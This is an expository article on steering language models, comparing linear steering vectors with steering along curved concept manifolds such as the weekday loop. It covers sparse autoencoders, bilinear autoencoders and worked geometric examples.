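# Steering language models along manifolds found by sparse autoencoders

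## Steering, sparse autoencoders and curved features

Steering a language model means changing the numbers it computes as it runs, so that its output changes without any change to its prompt or weights. The usual method adds one fixed vector to those numbers, on the assumption that a concept such as a cheerful tone corresponds to a single direction in the model's internal space. Some concepts seem to have a different shape. For instance, the days of the week lie in order around a loop, and the years of the twentieth century lie along a winding curve. In October 2025, Dooms and Gauderis proposed finding such shapes, or manifolds, with an autoencoder (a network that learns to rebuild its input from a restricted code) and steering by moving along them.

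### Activations and how to change them

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token. Each layer takes a linear projection of that vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token, which is a point in that space. The axes of the space have no inherent meaning, because rotating the whole space along with the weights that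 act on it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning mostly in directions and subspaces rather than in single coordinates.

Finding a concept in an activation does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation partway through a run, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. They can add a vector to the activation, replace it, or ablate it, which means removing the information it holds.

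As an example of replacement, suppose the prompt asks what day comes two days after Monday. A researcher runs the model on the same question about Friday, saves the activation at the token "Friday", and puts it in place of the activation at "Monday" in the Monday run. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, the swapped activation contained the weekday. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the Monday question the base input, the Friday question the source input, and the swap an interchange intervention. Many researchers call the swap activation patching. A distributed version rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps only some of them, and rotates back, so a researcher can replace the part that holds the weekday and leave the rest alone.

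What a patch shows also depends on which run supplies the activation. Copying from a clean run into a corrupted one, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls denoising, shows whether the activation suffices to restore a behaviour. Copying the other way, called noising, shows whether the behaviour depends on it. The new value can also be computed instead of copied from a run. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) overwrite activations with computed points, including points that no prompt in their data produced.

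Ablation replaces an activation with something uninformative: zeros, an average over many inputs, random noise, or the activation from an unrelated input. (The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) includes all of these under "activation patching".) Zeros are the simplest choice, but according to *The Hydra Effect* (2023) they typically put a network in a state unlike any that occurred in training, whereas an activation from another input at least occurs naturally. Steering carries the same risk, because an output may change only because the intervention has pushed the model into a state that ordinary inputs never produce.

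### Linear steering

Linear steering replaces an activation $h$ with

$$h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a fixed vector for the concept and $\alpha$ is a number that sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the concept and a negative one pushes away from it.

One common way to get $v$ is the difference of means. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, collect activations $H^+$ from texts that express a concept and activations $H^-$ from texts that do not, and subtract the averages:

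$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h.$$

They rescale $v$ to length one. To choose $\alpha$, they try several strengths on half of their test instructions and keep the one that scores best, then report the result on the other half.

The difference of means needs labelled examples for each concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and one of these directions can serve as the steering vector $v$. In the best-known case, cited by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Templeton and colleagues found a dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they raised its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge.

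A third form of linear steering moves in a straight line from one known activation, $h_0$, to another, $h_1$, through the points $h_0 + t(h_1 - h_0)$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. This is the same operation as before, with $v = h_1 - h_0$ and $\alpha = t$.

### From single directions to small subspaces

All of this relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model encodes each concept as a direction and adds these directions together to form an activation. People use the name for several different claims, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee and colleagues separate a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. The strong version has counterexamples, but the weak one is very hard to refute. The survey also credits Park and colleagues with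 separating three claims: that all the example pairs for a concept share a subspace, that a linear readout can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. Only the third is directly about steering.

Whether a concept counts as linear can depend on how it is defined, so a concept that looks curved or tangled may just be the wrong one to look for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues probed a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers on the model's activations distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but they distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy at the best layer.

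Weekdays are a harder case for the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations. It disputes only the first. In *Circuits Updates*, Olah (2024) adopts this distinction and argues that the second claim is the one that matters. He considers a representation linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature makes it more intense, however many dimensions it has. He thinks most existing methods would still work if features had several dimensions, but that the field would have to start over if features did not combine by addition.

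The multidimensional form of the hypothesis keeps the sum and gives each feature more room. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, state it in a form that amounts to

$$h = \sum_{f} \rho_f\, u_f, \qquad \rho_f > 0,\quad u_f \in V_f,\quad \|u_f\| = 1,$$

where the sum runs over the features present in the input and $V_f$ is a small subspace that belongs to feature $f$. The number $\rho_f$ is the feature's strength, and the unit vector $u_f$ encodes its value. For the weekday feature, $\rho_f$ measures how strongly a day of the week is present at all, while $u_f$ points to Tuesday's place or to Friday's. The ordinary hypothesis is the special case in which $u_f$ never changes, so that a feature has a strength and nothing else.

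Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. This definition answers the objection that any two-dimensional feature is really two one-dimensional features. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently. The breed of a dog would also be reducible if each breed had its own direction, because no two of those directions would be active together. Real data meet these conditions only approximately, so they measure degrees of reducibility and concede that the resulting judgement may be partly subjective.

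### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If activations are sums of features, one can try to undo the addition. The obstacle is that a model seems to hold many more features than it has dimensions, in directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. This arrangement, superposition, is workable as long as few features are active at once. An SAE exploits the same condition. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

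$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh), \qquad \hat h = Dz = \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column $d_i$ of $D$ is the decoder direction of one SAE feature, and $z_i$ is that feature's strength on this input. Training picks $E$ and $D$ to minimise, over a large set of activations,

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active features and charges $\lambda$ for each. Because a count has no useful gradient, practitioners substitute a smoother penalty or cap the number of active features outright. (Real SAEs usually also have bias terms, which change nothing here.)

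As a small example, suppose activations have two dimensions and an SAE has three features, whose decoder directions point 120 degrees apart: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder uses the same three vectors, and $\lambda = 0.1$. The activation $h = (-1, 1.73)$ has dot products $-1$, $2$ and $-1$ with them. The ReLU turns these into $z = (0, 2, 0)$, and the decoder returns $2d_2 = (-1, 1.73)$, a perfect reconstruction from one feature. The loss is $0 + 0.1 = 0.1$.

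When $h = (0.5, 0.87)$, which is $d_1 + d_2$, the encoder gives $z = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and the decoder returns $(0.25, 0.43)$, which has the right direction but half the length. The squared error is $0.25$, two features are active, and the loss is $0.45$. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this case but spoil the first one, because $d_1$ and $d_2$ are not perpendicular and each feature's activation includes interference from the other. Training has to resolve such conflicts in favour of the most common inputs.

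The second activation can also represent a point on a circle, halfway between two of the dictionary's directions. The numbers in $z$ are the same as they would be with interference, but here the SAE is approximating a position on a curve by sharing it between two neighbouring features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement tiling when each feature covers only its own stretch of the curve.

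A feature's encoder and decoder vectors coincide here, but they can differ. The decoder direction is what the feature adds to the activation, and the encoder vector is used to detect the feature in that activation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats the corresponding assumptions, linear representation and linear accessibility, as separate. Steering with an SAE feature normally uses the decoder direction because the aim is to add what the feature would add.

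### The weekday loop

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They grouped the questions by correct answer and averaged the activations in each group to get a centroid for each day. The Friday centroid, for example, averages over "four days after Monday", "three days after Tuesday" and so on, so that differences in wording cancel out. The seven centroids lie in order around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Averaging the model's output probabilities in the same way gives one output distribution per day.

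The loop is a simple example of a manifold, which here means a curved low-dimensional shape on which a concept's activations appear to lie. A point's position on the loop can be given by a single number $u$, called an intrinsic coordinate. Monday is $u = 0$, Tuesday is $u = 1$ and so on up to $u = 6$ for Sunday, with $u = 7$ back at Monday. A function $s(u)$ turns this coordinate into a full activation with thousands of entries. Wurgaft and colleagues get $s$ by fitting a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, through the centroids. The coordinate $u = 1.5$ then gives an activation between Tuesday and Wednesday, even though no question in the data has that answer.

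Discussions of curved features often run together the dimension of a shape, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it, and whether it bends. These are separate properties, as idealised cases show:

| Shape | Dimension of the shape | Dimension of the flat space | Curved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature's strength along a fixed direction | 1 | 1 | no |
| Two quantities on two fixed directions | 2 | 2 | no |
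| A circle | 1 | 2 | yes |
| A loop that also rises and dips | 1 | 3 | yes |
| Colours by hue and lightness, on a bowl-shaped surface | 2 | 3 | yes |

A feature can be multidimensional without being curved, in which case a straight line between two of its values stays in the feature's plane. A circle is one-dimensional but curved, so a straight line between any two of its points leaves the circle and passes through its interior.

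Actual weekday activations are closer to the fourth row than to the third. Engels and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's weekday and month features in two dimensions and saw circles. Modell and colleagues took the same features, rescaled every point to length one, added a third dimension to the plot, and found that the loops weave up and down through it. They suggest that this bending lets later layers read out more functions of the represented quantity. If a quantity $x$ lies along a straight line, a linear projection in a later layer can recover only multiples of $x$, perhaps plus a constant. If the curve also has a component proportional to $x^2$, a projection can recover quadratic functions of $x$ too, and so on for higher powers. They don't show that Mistral uses the bending this way, but Olah had already warned on similar grounds against keeping a clean two-dimensional picture and dismissing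 the remaining dimensions as noise. Wurgaft and colleagues keep 64 dimensions when they fit their curves.

Engels and colleagues observe that the radius of their circles reflects how strong the feature is, so the full set of weekday activations looks more like a cone than a ring. Modell and colleagues rescale activations to length one, which removes the strength and leaves the value.

Nobody has shown that any of these shapes is a manifold in the mathematical sense, a set that looks like flat space near every point. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and they adopt the strict definition only as a working assumption. The weekday data are seven clusters of points, which do not make a curve. The curve in Llama 3.1 8B is smooth only because it is a spline fitted through seven averages. Olah proposed a test: if a model represents midnight on Tuesday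 as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had found nothing between adjacent days when they looked at plain weekday tokens. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and the activations moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a two-dimensional projection at a single layer, and it doesn't show that the model uses the positions in between.

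## The case for steering with manifolds that autoencoders discover

If the days of the week lie on a loop, the obvious way to turn Monday into Thursday is to move the activation three places around it. This requires a map from positions to activations, like the spline $s(u)$ that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted using known answers. An autoencoder trains on unlabelled activations, so it might supply the map, or a good part of it, for concepts that nobody has labelled. Modell and colleagues gave a theory of why such a map should exist. Five months later, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) introduced an autoencoder that produces candidate subspaces for curved concepts, and proposed steering with them.

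### A feature as a space of values

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of possible values with a distance between any two of them. "Eiffel Tower" has a single value, because it is either present in a text or absent. A continuous feature has an interval or a circle of values. For dates, they use the distance

$$d(x, y) = \min(|x-y|,\; 365-|x-y|),$$

which puts 31 December next to 1 January.

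Their first hypothesis is that a continuous, one-to-one map $\phi$ takes each value $z$ to the unit vector that encodes it (the $u_f$ of the multidimensional linear representation hypothesis). If the set of values is closed and bounded, the inverse of $\phi$ is also continuous, so the encoded values have the same topology as the original values. An interval becomes a curve that never breaks or crosses itself, a circle becomes a closed loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points. The map can still bend and stretch the shape in any way.

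A second hypothesis limits the stretching. For values that are close together, the cosine similarity of their encodings depends only on the distance between them:

$$\cos\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0.$$

The negative slope means that similarity falls as the values move apart. From the two hypotheses, Modell and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ is a path through the values and $\gamma$ is the corresponding path through the encodings, their lengths satisfy

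$$L(\gamma) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L(\eta).$$

The proof divides the path into small steps. Since the encodings have length one, the squared length of a step between them is $2(1 - \cos)$, which is $2(1 - g(d^2))$. A value has similarity 1 with itself, so $g(0) = 1$, and for small $d$ the squared length is about $-2g'(0)d^2$. Each step is therefore about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long among the encodings as among the values. Adding up the steps and letting their length go to zero gives the theorem. The factor depends only on the slope of $g$ at zero.

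This would determine the step size for steering, because equal changes in the value would correspond to equal distances along the curve, wherever on the curve the activation starts. The theorem applies only to distances along the curve, not to straight lines between distant values.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on years in GPT-2 small, using activations for twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues had isolated at layer 7 with an SAE. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and estimated distances along the curve by adding up the lengths of the links. The years came out in almost perfect order, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. They then measured each year by $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the distances matched with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale,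 the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910, so a steering step of fixed length would cover far fewer years near the end of the century than near the start. Modell and colleagues tried the logarithm only after plain years had failed to fit, so the 0.99 correlation is evidence that some sensible metric fits, but not that the theory predicted which one.

Their other examples, dates and colours, are less directly relevant to steering because they come from an OpenAI text-embedding model rather than from inside a model that writes text. Dates fit the circular distance well (a correlation of 0.97), and colours fit it less well. For both, they first had to project the data onto a few principal components, the directions of greatest variation. They doubt that the discarded components were just noise, since those often showed clear structure.

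The method also depends on someone guessing the metric in advance. Modell and colleagues point out that this is easy for years and hard for emotions. They still recommend learning the map $\phi$ for steering, though they ran no steering experiments. They think SAEs could help, because they conjecture that the sparsity penalty will lead an SAE to learn decoder directions that trace the manifold. They also hope that others will develop "manifold-aware" SAEs. If the conjecture holds, an ordinary SAE's dictionary would contain points along the curve, but someone would still have to work out which points belong together and in what order.

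### Features that multiply

Dooms and Gauderis start from the difficulty of combining SAE features. Training often splits one concept into several narrow features, or gives a specific feature some of the inputs that a general one should cover. Adding two such features widens the range of inputs covered and doesn't combine two ideas. The ReLU makes this worse, they argue, because what a group of features responds to then depends on the data. They replace each feature with a product of two measurements of the activation $h$:

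$$f(h) = (l \cdot h)(r \cdot h),$$

where training chooses the vectors $l$ and $r$. They call this a bilinear latent. It is positive when $h$ points along both vectors or against both, and negative when $h$ points along one and against the other. Reversing $h$ changes nothing, so $f(h) = f(-h)$.

Products of this kind are easy to combine. A weighted sum of latents is a quadratic form,

$$F(h) = \sum_j c_j\,(l_j \cdot h)(r_j \cdot h) = h^\top Q\, h,$$

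where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix that one can write down from the weights. The eigenvectors of $Q$ with non-zero eigenvalues are the directions that $F$ depends on, and those with the largest eigenvalues matter most. Dooms and Gauderis can therefore extract the subspace of a combined latent without running any text through the model. The signs of the eigenvalues determine the shapes on which $F$ is constant. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors and

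$$F(h) = (v_1 \cdot h)^2 + (v_2 \cdot h)^2,$$

then $F$ is constant on circles in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$. Other choices give ellipsoids, hyperboloids and cones.

A single latent is nonlinear in $h$ but linear in the products $h_i h_j$ of its entries. The autoencoder exploits this by reconstructing the whole table of products, $H = h \otimes h$, where an SAE reconstructs $h$ itself. Its encoder is a matrix $B$ with one row per latent, and its decoder is the same matrix transposed:

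$$z = BH, \qquad \hat H = B^\top B H.$$

Dooms and Gauderis worked mainly on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba. There $h$ has 1,024 entries, the table has over a million, and the autoencoder has 16,384 latents. Computing such a table for every token would be slow, but the reconstruction error expands into terms that never need it:

$$\|\hat H - H\|^2 = z^\top (BB^\top) z - 2\,z^\top z + \|h\|^4.$$

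If $L$ and $R$ are the matrices whose rows are the vectors $l_j$ and $r_j$, then $BB^\top$ is the entry-by-entry product of $LL^\top$ and $RR^\top$.

Training also adds a penalty for latents that respond to too many inputs. For the $n$ values that a latent takes over a batch of tokens, collected in a vector $a$, the penalty is

$$\frac{\|a\|_1/\|a\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt n - 1}.$$

This is 0 if a single token activates the latent and 1 if all tokens activate it equally. Halving every value leaves the penalty unchanged, so training can't reduce it by shrinking a latent towards zero, which is how many SAE features die.

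To find latents that belong together, Dooms and Gauderis add a matrix $D$ that compresses the 16,384 latents into 2,048 mixtures before decoding. Latents that interact during reconstruction have large entries in $D^\top D$. Starting from one latent, they take the ten largest entries in its row of $D^\top D$, form a weighted sum $Q$ of the corresponding latents, and keep the three most important eigenvectors of $Q$. They use data only in the last step, when they project the 64,000 most strongly activating of 256,000 inputs into the space spanned by these eigenvectors and inspect the plot.

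### The shapes so far

The published pictures include an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for different senses of "new". Two others, for verb negation and for subordinating conjunctions, look like ordinary linear features. The projection is linear, so it can't bend a straight arrangement into a circle, though it can hide bends in the dimensions it drops.

Dooms and Gauderis report that they inspected about 50 candidates over roughly an hour and picked the most interesting ones. Most concepts looked linear, though about half the candidates also showed some nonlinear structure. For comparison, they plot the first four latents in the dictionary. One combines words like "global" and "international" with "believe" and "think", apparently because the two groups share a subspace. Another is a single direction for conditional clauses and is strongest on "if". The other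 two respond to phrases such as "at the" and to "and" after a comma. None of the four looks like a curve one could steer along. On their project web page, *Bilinear Autoencoders*, they describe the aim as extracting subspaces "likely to contain interesting manifolds", which fits the evidence better than the paper's title does.

The sequel, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2026), builds the grouping into training. Each latent, called a composite latent, combines a few squared projections $(w \cdot h)^2$, with 99.9 per cent of the possible connections set to zero. On Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, composites reconstruct activations better than single squared projections do, and five dimensions capture most composites well. A circle centred on the origin needs a composite of two squared projections, and a sphere needs three. An SAE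 would need at least as many separate features, and someone would have to group them afterwards.

They sort the shapes into four kinds, and only some would suit steering along a curve. Some latents have intermediate positions to move through. One places uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, with intermediate cases, and another places "de" in names such as Catherine de' Medici between the English "of" and unrelated uses of "de". Other latents consist of separate clusters, such as the tokens of "U.S.", and a path from one cluster to the next would cross a region where they found few or no activations. The remaining kinds are cones, where the concept mostly has a direction and a strength, and latents that are positive on one set of contexts and negative on another.

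It is also unclear whether a second autoencoder would find the same shapes. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. The individual latents agreed by just 15 to 50 per cent, but the subspaces they spanned agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. Dooms and Gauderis had already argued in the first paper that agreement between subspaces matters more, since one can rotate and mix bilinear latents freely. That is reasonable for describing a model's geometry, but less reassuring for steering, which requires picking one latent and hoping that it corresponds to a concept.

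### The proposal

The 2025 paper discusses steering in only one sentence, in a list of future work, where Dooms and Gauderis suggest using the manifolds "as a basis for (automated) causal interventions to verify and nonlinearly steer model behaviour". Such interventions could test whether the model relies on a discovered manifold, or control the model by moving along it.

In the slides *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) motivate steering along manifolds with an invented model that jails a defendant arrested on a Monday and frees one arrested on a Friday. If the days lay along a line, adding Thursday to Monday would give Friday. If they lie on a loop, the sum matches no day, and the invented model answers with nonsense. For seven evenly spaced days on a circle of radius 1, the sum lies 0.45 from the centre, in the direction of the midpoint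 between Tuesday and Wednesday. The example is a little unfair to linear steering, because its users would instead add the vector from Monday to Friday. That works exactly for Monday, but adding the same vector to Tuesday does not give Saturday.

Much of the hoped-for benefit is less work for researchers. Dooms and Gauderis trained on about 8 million tokens, in roughly ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, and needed neither the labels nor the ordering of values that the weekday spline requires. If a composite latent covers a whole concept, a researcher could also steer with that one latent, where an SAE might offer a different feature for each stretch of the curve. And because each latent has its own subspace, a program could go through the whole dictionary, move activations within each subspace and record how the output changes. The 2026 autoencoder's public viewer has 8,192 latents,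 far more than anyone would test by hand. Anthropic's model Claude wrote their short labels in a single pass, and nobody has evaluated them.

### What an intervention would involve

Neither paper gives a recipe for steering. The formulas below are a derivation from the definition of a bilinear latent. Adding a vector $\delta$ to the activation changes the latent by

$$f(h+\delta) - f(h) = \delta \cdot \nabla f(h) + (l\cdot\delta)(r\cdot\delta), \qquad \nabla f(h) = (r\cdot h)\,l + (l\cdot h)\,r.$$

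For small steps the last term is negligible, and the fastest way to raise $f$ is to move along $\nabla f(h)$, which depends on $h$. Suppose $l = (1,0)$ and $r = (0,1)$, so that $f$ is the product of two coordinates. At $h = (2,1)$ the gradient is $(1,2)$, and at $h = (1,3)$ it is $(3,1)$. An SAE feature has the same decoder direction at both points. Because $f$ quadruples when $h$ doubles in length, a higher $f$ may only reflect a longer vector. Dooms and Gauderis rescale activations to length one before training, so anyone who steers this way should compare activations at equal length.

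*WAQS* (2026) uses an input-dependent direction of this kind, but its quadratic function is a probe trained to score one chosen concept, not an autoencoder latent. The probe has the form $h^\top W h + w \cdot h + b$, with $W$ symmetric, and the method moves each activation $h$ along the gradient $2Wh + w$, so the direction changes with every token the model generates.

Following the gradient makes a concept stronger or weaker. Changing its value, from Monday to Tuesday say, takes a different move. Suppose the weekdays lie on a circle centred on the origin, in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$, and an autoencoder has found the composite latent $F(h) = (v_1\cdot h)^2 + (v_2\cdot h)^2$. Then $F$ is the square of the strength $\rho$, and its gradient points straight out from the centre of the circle. A step along the gradient makes the weekday more strongly present and leaves the day alone. To change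 the day, one keeps $F$ constant and rotates:

$$h' = h - Ph + \rho\,(\cos\theta\; v_1 + \sin\theta\; v_2),$$

where $Ph$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the plane and $\theta$ is the new angle. With $\rho = 2$ and Monday at angle zero, the coordinates in the plane go from $(2, 0)$ for Monday to $(1.25, 1.56)$ for Tuesday, and $F$ stays at 4. Everything outside the plane stays as it was. One latent thus provides two controls, which correspond to the strength $\rho_f$ and the value $u_f$ of the multidimensional hypothesis.

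This example is simpler than real data. Dooms and colleagues hope that with the manifold's geometry in the weights, "we can mathematically ensure we do not steer off-manifold", but one latent's weights can't guarantee that. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the set of points where $F$ has a given value has 1,023 dimensions, while the weekday loop has one. Keeping the edit inside the latent's own subspace removes most of the extra dimensions, and if that subspace is a plane, only the circle remains. But if the subspace has three dimensions, the constant-$F$ surface has two, and real activations may occupy only a thin curve or a few clusters on it. A researcher has to run text through the model to find out which. They also have to do this to learn what the angle means, because nothing in the weights identifies 51 degrees as Tuesday. Discovering the manifold may require no labels, but steering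 toward a particular value still requires a person or program to read the tokens.

It might seem simpler to steer as one does with an SAE: change a latent's value, decode, and put the result back into the model. With a bilinear autoencoder this runs into trouble, because the decoder returns a table of products and the model needs an activation. The activation $(2,1)$ has the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

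Suppose an edit doubles the product of the two coordinates and leaves their squares alone. The table becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and no activation matches it, since coordinates with squares 4 and 1 can't have a product of 4. Even without an edit, as Dooms and Gauderis note, the reconstructed table is not in general the table of any single activation. One could take the activation whose table is closest, which here is about $(2.14, 1.48)$. Its coordinates have a product of 3.2, short of the intended 4, and the square of the second coordinate has more than doubled although the edit was not supposed to touch it.

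Decoding also loses the sign. The activations $h$ and $-h$ have the same table, so even a perfect reconstruction leaves two candidates. For a small edit, a researcher can keep whichever is closer to the original, but the choice is harder for a large move. On a circle centred on the origin, opposite points produce the same value on every latent that depends only on that plane, so those latents cannot distinguish Monday from the point midway between Thursday and Friday. An off-centre circle, like the one for year digits, has at most one such pair of points. A linear term like the $w \cdot h$ in *WAQS* breaks the symmetry, and Dooms and Gauderis list a related idea, adding bias terms, as future work.

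Both obstacles come from decoding a table back into an activation. The weekday rotation avoids this step because the researcher edits $h$ directly and uses the latent's weights only to define the plane. This looks like the more practical way to carry out the proposal, although it requires data to show where in the plane the activations lie.

### Attempts to join discovery and steering

Dooms and colleagues had not carried out the proposal by May 2026. Their follow-up paper names causal ablation of the latents as the most fruitful next step and mentions more reliable steering as a possibility. Others have taken up parts of the idea. *MetaSteer* (2026) cites Modell and colleagues as one reason for nonlinear, context-dependent steering, but it learns the intervention through training without first looking for a manifold.

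The closest attempt in a language model is *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, by Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026). They train an encoder on activations from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the distance between the output distributions that the model produces from them. They then steer along the shortest path between two activations under this measure, where a move counts as longer the more it changes the output. Nobody has to label the prompts, compute centroids or specify that the weekdays form a loop. The method reached the intended answer on all four tasks they tried, but it gave more natural paths than simpler methods on only two of them. Oozeer and colleagues describe it as label-free but not unsupervised, since they supply the list of tokens that make up the concept, such as the names of the seven days. The encoder learns the geometry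 of the concept, but a researcher still has to choose the concept first, and Dooms and Gauderis want to automate that step.

In synthetic data, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) does join the two steps. Each data point mixes two concepts, and each concept has two hidden numbers, $s$ and $u$. The generator expands these into $(s, u, s^2, su, u^2)$ and rotates the results together into ten observed dimensions, so that each concept occupies a curved surface. Autoencoders trained without labels for the hidden numbers compress the ten dimensions to four. The experiment then makes 10,000 edits, each to one concept, and checks that the edited concept changes as intended and the other stays the same. Every check the experimenters had set in advance came out positive. They had the advantage of knowing that there were exactly two concepts of two dimensions each, and built the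 decoder with two branches to match.

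## The case for steering along straight lines

Steering along a discovered manifold requires finding the subspace, working out where the activations lie in it, and reading enough text to learn what each position means. Linear steering needs only some texts that express a concept and some that don't, or one SAE feature with a usable label. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. After that, steering takes one vector addition per token, without needing to know whether the concept's values form a loop, a curve or a few clusters, or what order they come in. A curved method has to perform well enough to justify the extra work, and for many targets it may not.

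### Small steps

Any smooth curve looks straight from close up. If $s(u)$ is the activation at position $u$, then

$$s(u+\varepsilon) = s(u) + \varepsilon\, s'(u) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 s''(u) + \dots$$

The first two terms describe a straight step along the tangent. The rest is the error, which shrinks with the square of the step's length. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring days are 0.87 apart. A step along the tangent from Monday, with a tenth of the length of the arc to Tuesday, ends 0.004 from the intended point on the circle. A step with the full length of the arc ends 0.39 from Tuesday.

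However, the tangent changes direction around the circle. On the far side it points the opposite way, so a vector that moves Monday activations forwards in the week moves activations between Thursday and Friday backwards. The argument therefore supports only small steps with a vector chosen for the starting point, which is less than advocates of linear steering usually claim.

The model's response to a small step is also nearly linear. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, considers a quantity $\phi$ computed later in the model, such as the strength of an SAE feature a few layers on. Adding a small multiple of a decoder direction $d$ changes it by about

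$$\phi(h+\alpha d) - \phi(h) \approx \alpha\, \nabla\phi(h)\cdot d.$$

Duan offers this only as motivation. It holds for any smooth $\phi$ if $\alpha$ is small enough, whatever the shape of the concept, so a linear response to weak steering is not evidence that the concept is a straight line. Steering in practice may also not be weak. In AxBench, the strength is a multiple of the largest activation that the feature or vector reached on a set of texts, so it is not necessarily small.

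### More or less of a concept

Many steering targets are amounts, such as how cheerful the tone is or how often the model refuses. Steering towards them doesn't require finding the right position on a curve. Even on the weekday loop, steering straight outwards is enough to strengthen the representation of a day.

Refusal is the classic example. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) finds such a direction by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. O'Brien and colleagues later steered refusal with SAE features, which, according to Duan, improved the targeted safety behaviour but degraded unrelated capabilities.

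Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a formula for how much a given strength should do. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether various statements were things it would say, and measured the probability $p$ of the answer that fitted a chosen persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They varied the number $N$ of earlier answers in the prompt that already fitted the persona, from 0 to 128, and the strength $m$ of a difference-of-means vector. Their model is

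$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{k}, \qquad k < 1.$$

The left side is the log odds of the persona's answer. On the right, $b$ is the model's initial tendency, $\gamma N^k$ is the evidence from the examples, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If the log odds are a linear readout $w \cdot h$ plus a constant, then adding $mv$ to the activation $h$ changes them by $m(w \cdot v)$, whatever $h$ was. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief and the examples as evidence.

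A steady change in log odds changes probability unevenly. Suppose each unit of steering multiplies the odds of a persona answer by ten. If the answer starts with a probability of 1 per cent, it rises to 9 per cent after one unit, 50 after two and 91 after three. The same step changes the probability little at the start and much more in the middle, so behaviour can flip suddenly even though the log odds respond linearly.

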